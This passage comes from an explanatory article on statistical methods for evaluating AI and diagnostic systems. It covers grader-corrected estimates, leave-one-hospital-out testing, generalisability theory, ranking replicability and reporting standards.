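A bad grader can make the estimate worse than one based on the staff marks alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, which researchers estimate from the cases that both the staff and the grader have marked. A weight of 0 removes the grader's influence, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The table gives standard errors in points for the company's example, where the grader is 5 points too generous in every row.

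| Grader and staff disagree on | Staff marks alone | Full correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of answers | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 9% of answers | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20% of answers | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the basic method is identical to a survey estimator that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976, and that the weighted version matches another standard survey method. Angelopoulos and colleagues had acknowledged the connection for averages in their paper, and extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. As in Neyman's surveys, the method is valid because the 300 cases are chosen at random, and the grader affects only the precision.

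### How the correction goes wrong

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions. The cases that people mark must come from the same population as the rest, the grader must not have learned from those cases, and the grader must have the information it needs for every case.

The first assumption fails if the staff choose convenient answers to mark. Suppose the grader scores short answers 2 points too high and long ones 8 points too high, and each kind makes up half of the records. Staff who mark only short answers will subtract 2 points instead of 5, and report 80% instead of 77%. Song and colleagues found that no method they tested was safe when the chance of having a label depended on the unknown answer itself. Using only the human labels was biased too.

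The second assumption fails if somebody rewrites the grader's instructions until it agrees with the staff on the 300 answers. The grader will then look more accurate on those answers than it is on the other 10,000. Song and colleagues showed the effect with satellite images and house prices. When they trained the price predictor on the same houses they used to correct it, the confidence intervals were too narrow, so they contained the true value less often than they should have. The company can avoid this by adjusting the grader on a separate set of answers.

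Mozer describes how a pooled correction can mislead researchers comparing systems. Suppose the grader accepts 82% of one model's answers and 80% of another's, but overstates the first figure by 5 points because it favours that model's style, and the second by only 1 point. The true figures are 77% and 79%. If the company pools the staff marks for both models and subtracts the average correction of 3 points from each, it gets 79% and 77%, and picks the wrong model. Marking more answers doesn't help, because subtracting the same correction from both models leaves the 2-point gap unchanged. Each model needs its own correction, as does each hospital or group of patients being compared. This requires enough human marks in every group, which uses up some of the savings.

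Liu and colleagues ask whether the correction is needed if researchers use the grader's scores to choose which cases people mark. They use stratified sampling, dividing the cases into ten groups with similar automatic scores. The company's grader only accepts or rejects answers, so its example has two groups. Choosing the 300 answers for staff to mark from these groups in proportion to their size gives a standard error of 1.7 points, the same as the weighted correction.

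They tested this on three sets of human preferences between language models' answers, and on 19 systems that each answered 1,000 questions and cited their evidence. All the human marks already existed, so they could hide them, reveal a quarter, and compare each estimate with the full result. After grouping by score, even the best fixed correction reduced the average squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Using a first batch of human marks to decide where to collect the rest helped on the question-answering systems, but in only one of eight set-ups with preference data.

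Scoring each system more accurately did not always lead to a better choice of system. Some of the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the stratified sample and adding corrections only if they are shown to improve the score, ranking or interval the evaluator wants to report. This is good advice for a company without a statistician, since fewer things can go wrong with the stratified sample.

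Some platforms choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes, which breaks the usual assumption of a fixed sampling plan. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of prediction-powered inference for these platforms. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning study size. The company would need about 1,000 staff marks with the grader, or about 1,800 without it, to lower the standard error to 1 point.

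None of this extends the result beyond the company's records. If next year's customers ask about a new product, the random sample of 300 answers will not cover their questions.

### Leaving out one source at a time

Researchers can estimate how a system would do at a hospital that supplied no data by training it on scans from all their hospitals except one, testing it on the one they left out, and repeating this until each hospital has been left out once. This gives a separate score for each hospital. Splitting the scans at random does not test how the system would do at a new hospital, because scans from every hospital end up in both the training and the test data, so the system can learn local habits, such as ward codes, that improve its test score.

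Suppose five hospitals supply 200 test scans each, and the scores are as follows:

| Hospital left out of training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 88% | 85% | 90% | 74% | 83% | 84% |

If the researchers treat the 1,000 scans as independent, the margin of error on the 84% is 2.3 points. But a claim about hospitals in general is based on only five hospitals, whose scores have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so the margin on the average is 7.7 points. The margin for a sixth hospital's score is about 19 points, because that hospital will differ from the average just as these five do. The researchers can therefore expect it to score anywhere above about 65%.

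The lowest score is often the most useful. Hospital 4 might have an older scanner, sicker patients or a different rule for labelling the disease, and the researchers can look at its scans to find out. If its radiologists count borderline cases as healthy, the problem is the labels, and retraining the system on more scans would not solve it.

The data researchers leave out of training has to match the claim they are making. Leaving out some patients tests whether a system works on new patients at the same hospitals, but a claim about new hospitals requires leaving out whole hospitals, and a claim about new countries requires leaving out countries. A company that wants to use a coding agent on its own code should care most about results on whole projects that the agent's developers kept out of training.

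The procedure has several weaknesses. Each system trains on four hospitals, while the final one will train on all five and may do slightly better. The five scores are not fully independent, because any two systems share most of their training data. If a team tries 50 designs and keeps the one with the best average, it has tuned to all five hospitals, and the adaptivity gap inflates the average. The team can avoid this by using only the training hospitals to choose the design each time. All five hospitals may also share something, such as a supplier or country, that the target hospital does not.

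Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial language model, but they can drop one source at a time from the test data and recalculate the result. This shows whether a conclusion depends on a single hospital or benchmark, but not how the model would have performed if it hadn't seen that source in training.

### Which differences cause the variation?

When an evaluation is repeated, the score might change because of the cases, the annotators or the system's own randomness, as well as the hospital. Researchers can measure these effects separately with generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 and Robert Brennan later developed. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to ratings by language models, the question is how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others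 that the researcher would have accepted equally well.

The researcher first decides what to measure, such as a system's accuracy, and which conditions count as interchangeable, such as any hospital in the region and any qualified radiologist. They then run a study that varies these conditions and estimate how much of the variance each one causes. In a second step, called a decision study, they use these estimates to predict how precise other study designs would be.

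Take the five hospitals again. The variance of their scores is 38.5 squared points (the square of 6.2). Chance in which 200 scans each hospital supplied would produce about 6.7 of that, so about 32 reflects real differences between hospitals. Suppose that two radiologists both label a batch of scans, and comparing the scores under each set of labels suggests a variance of 4 between annotators. Suppose also that the system includes a language model whose verdict sometimes changes between runs. Of the variance of 1,344 on a single verdict, 1,200 comes from differences between scans and 144 from reruns. With *H* hospitals, *A* annotators who each label every scan, *C* scans per hospital and *R* runs, the standard error of the average score is

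$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{32}{H} + \frac{4}{A} + \frac{1200}{HC} + \frac{144}{HCR}}$$

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 hospitals, 200 scans each, 1 annotator, 1 run | 3.4 points |
| The same with 10 runs | 3.4 points |
| The same with 400 scans per hospital | 3.3 points |
| The same with 2 annotators | 3.1 points |
| 10 hospitals, 100 scans each, 1 annotator, 1 run | 2.9 points |
| 10 hospitals, 100 scans each, 2 annotators, 1 run | 2.6 points |

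Ten runs per scan waste computing time here. Doubling the scans doubles the labelling work and gains only a tenth of a point. Spreading the same 1,000 scans over ten hospitals requires no extra labelling and gains half a point, so the researchers should look for more hospitals next, then a second annotator.

Benchmarks differ in whether new questions or reruns would do more to make their scores precise. In *L2-Bench*, which has 1,000 tasks and three runs of each, differences between tasks caused 85% to 92% of the variance in a model's overall score. Unlimited reruns would narrow the error bars by less than a tenth, so only new tasks could narrow them much. NIST compared two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent from run to run but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions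 about whether an argument is logically valid, their answers to the same question varied more and their scores differed less between questions. New questions would therefore be the better use of extra testing on tables, but reruns could be more useful on the logic questions.

A study can't measure variation from a factor it held fixed. If only one radiologist labels the scans, leaving annotator variance out of the formula amounts to assuming that it is zero. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives a common example with automatic graders. Researchers often run the same model with the same prompt several times and report that its ratings agree. This shows only that the same prompt and model will give similar ratings again, since any bias from the prompt repeats in every run.

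*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses a decision study to assess whether an audit needs more repeated queries, more models or both. Its published estimates come from a simpler analysis that treats each pairing of a model and a prompt as one unit, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. Researchers can use these estimates to judge whether repeated queries help, but not to choose between adding models and adding prompts.

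Estimates of variance are also rough when there are few sources. With five hospitals, an estimated standard deviation of 6.2 points is compatible with a true value from about 4 to 18. The table above is a good guide to what to collect next, but the researchers should repeat the calculation once the new hospitals' scans arrive.

### Scores and rankings need different sums

Because hard scans can lower every system's score without changing the order, generalisability theory uses two kinds of error. Absolute error includes everything that moves the scores, and relative error includes only what changes the differences between systems, such as a hospital whose scans happen to suit one of them. For rankings, the usual summary is the generalisability coefficient:

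$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{\text{variance between systems}}{\text{variance between systems} + \text{relative error variance}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means the study would rank the systems in much the same order under other acceptable conditions.

Suppose the systems' true average scores have a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3 points). The variance between hospitals is 32, of which 24 affects all systems equally and so doesn't matter when comparing them. The other 8 arises because some hospitals suit some systems better than others. The random choice of 200 scans adds 4 per hospital, excluding differences in difficulty that all systems share. With one hospital, the coefficient is 9 / (9 + 12), or 0.43. With five, it is 9 / (9 + 12/5), or 0.79, and a sixth brings it above the conventional minimum of 0.8.

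*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied this to tests of how safely language models behave. The researchers ran the models on four benchmarks, each under four scaffolds, to check whether a model's position would hold on a different benchmark or scaffold. In a complete set of results for five models, about 59% of the random variance came from the pairing of model and benchmark, so a model could look safe on one benchmark and less safe on another. Without the benchmark that tests whether models flatter users by agreeing with them, the coefficient was 0.58, with an interval from 0 to 0.87. Two other versions of the analysis gave 0 and 0.37. The intervals are extremely wide because there were only five or six models, and these results can't support a general ranking of the models by safety. Running more test questions on the same four benchmarks would not help much, because the disagreement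 is between the benchmarks.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies a related calculation to measurements of what language models prefer. It compares how much of the variation comes from the model, regardless of the measuring method, with how much is specific to a particular pairing of model and method. If nearly all of it is specific to the pairing, a different method would probably have produced a different list of preferences. The study also repeated its analysis with each model removed in turn, to check whether a single unusual model produced the result.

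### How many datasets does a ranking need?

The variance formulas work on numbers, not rankings. In *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, Matteucci and Neumann (2026) propose a check that works on rankings directly. They define external validity as the probability that two independent runs of the same study, each on its own random selection of *n* datasets, will give similar results.

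The researcher has to define similarity by choosing a kernel, a function that takes two rankings and gives a number close to 1 if they are alike. One kernel compares only the place of a single system, another compares which systems come top, and a third compares the whole order. Each dataset produces one ranking, so a study produces a collection of rankings. Matteucci and Neumann use the kernel to calculate a distance between two such collections, which is zero if both contain the same rankings in the same proportions.

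In practice there is only one study, so they draw pairs of smaller studies at random from its datasets and measure the distance between each pair's results. They prove that this distance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of datasets, so quadrupling the datasets roughly halves it. A researcher can therefore run an experiment on ten datasets and estimate how many would bring 95% of the distances below a chosen tolerance. If the estimate is higher than ten, the researcher can add ten more datasets and repeat the check.

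They simulated this with the results of an older study, which compared 32 ways of turning categories such as "red" or "blue" into numbers for a classifier. The procedure stopped after 20 datasets, when the estimated number needed was 13. They then used all 40 available results to calculate that two studies of 13 datasets each would have agreed closely enough 97.5% of the time.

The method is useful because it gives researchers a stopping rule and makes them specify whether they care about the winner or the whole ranking. Bootstrapping the test cases of one dataset, by comparison, shows only whether the ranking would hold for a new sample of similar cases.

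A high value does not mean that one system is reliably better. If all systems were equally good and every dataset ranked them at random, two large studies would both find each ranking about equally often, and the result would count as externally valid. A test that is too hard can also produce a high value. When Matteucci and Neumann analysed 45 language models on a large collection of tasks, most models failed nearly everything on some tasks and tied, so the rankings agreed across almost any selection of subtasks. Researchers therefore need to look at the rankings themselves as well as at how well they replicate.

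Matteucci and Neumann state that their estimates cover only the pool of datasets from which the study drew. Extending the estimates to new datasets requires a pool that represents the target population, so researchers still need the comparison of shares described at the start. Matteucci and Neumann also tested the accuracy of their sample-size estimates on only one artificial set of rankings. Their method helps researchers plan studies of rankings but does not reduce the need for varied data.

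### What to report

Readers can't repeat these checks if a paper gives only a score. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. They ask designers to define what a benchmark measures and what it leaves out, justify the number of questions, and give an uncertainty estimate with every main score.

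Chandrahas built a library that compares two systems and prints, in one line, the difference, its 95% interval, the result of a paired test and the number of cases. This is a good minimum, but readers also need to know which population the interval describes. NIST asks evaluators to state whether their figure applies to the benchmark's own questions or to a wider set, and to disclose the assumptions of their statistical model.

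Studies of language models need to report more detail because the systems change so easily. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, recommend reporting the model's exact version and settings, the prompts and the surrounding software. They also recommend checking automatic judgements against human ones and including an open model that others can run. They cite an attempt to reproduce software-engineering studies from 2024. Of the 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and shared their materials, only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the published results.

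A short statement can cover most of what a reader needs. For the scanner example, it might read:

> We drew 100 scans at random from one hospital's 2025 archive, one per patient, 80 from scanner A and 20 from scanner B. Three radiologists labelled each scan, and we used the majority verdict. The system agreed with the majority on 86 scans (95% interval 78% to 91%). We had not scored any earlier version on these scans. For a hospital with 40% of its scans from A and 60% from B, we estimate 78% (66% to 90%), assuming that scans from each scanner are equally difficult at both hospitals. We have no results from other hospitals or scanners.

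The organisers should also publish a table with one row per scan, giving the scanner, the hospital, an anonymous patient code, each radiologist's verdict and each system's answer. A doctor whose hospital has a different mix of scanners can then redo the reweighting in a spreadsheet.
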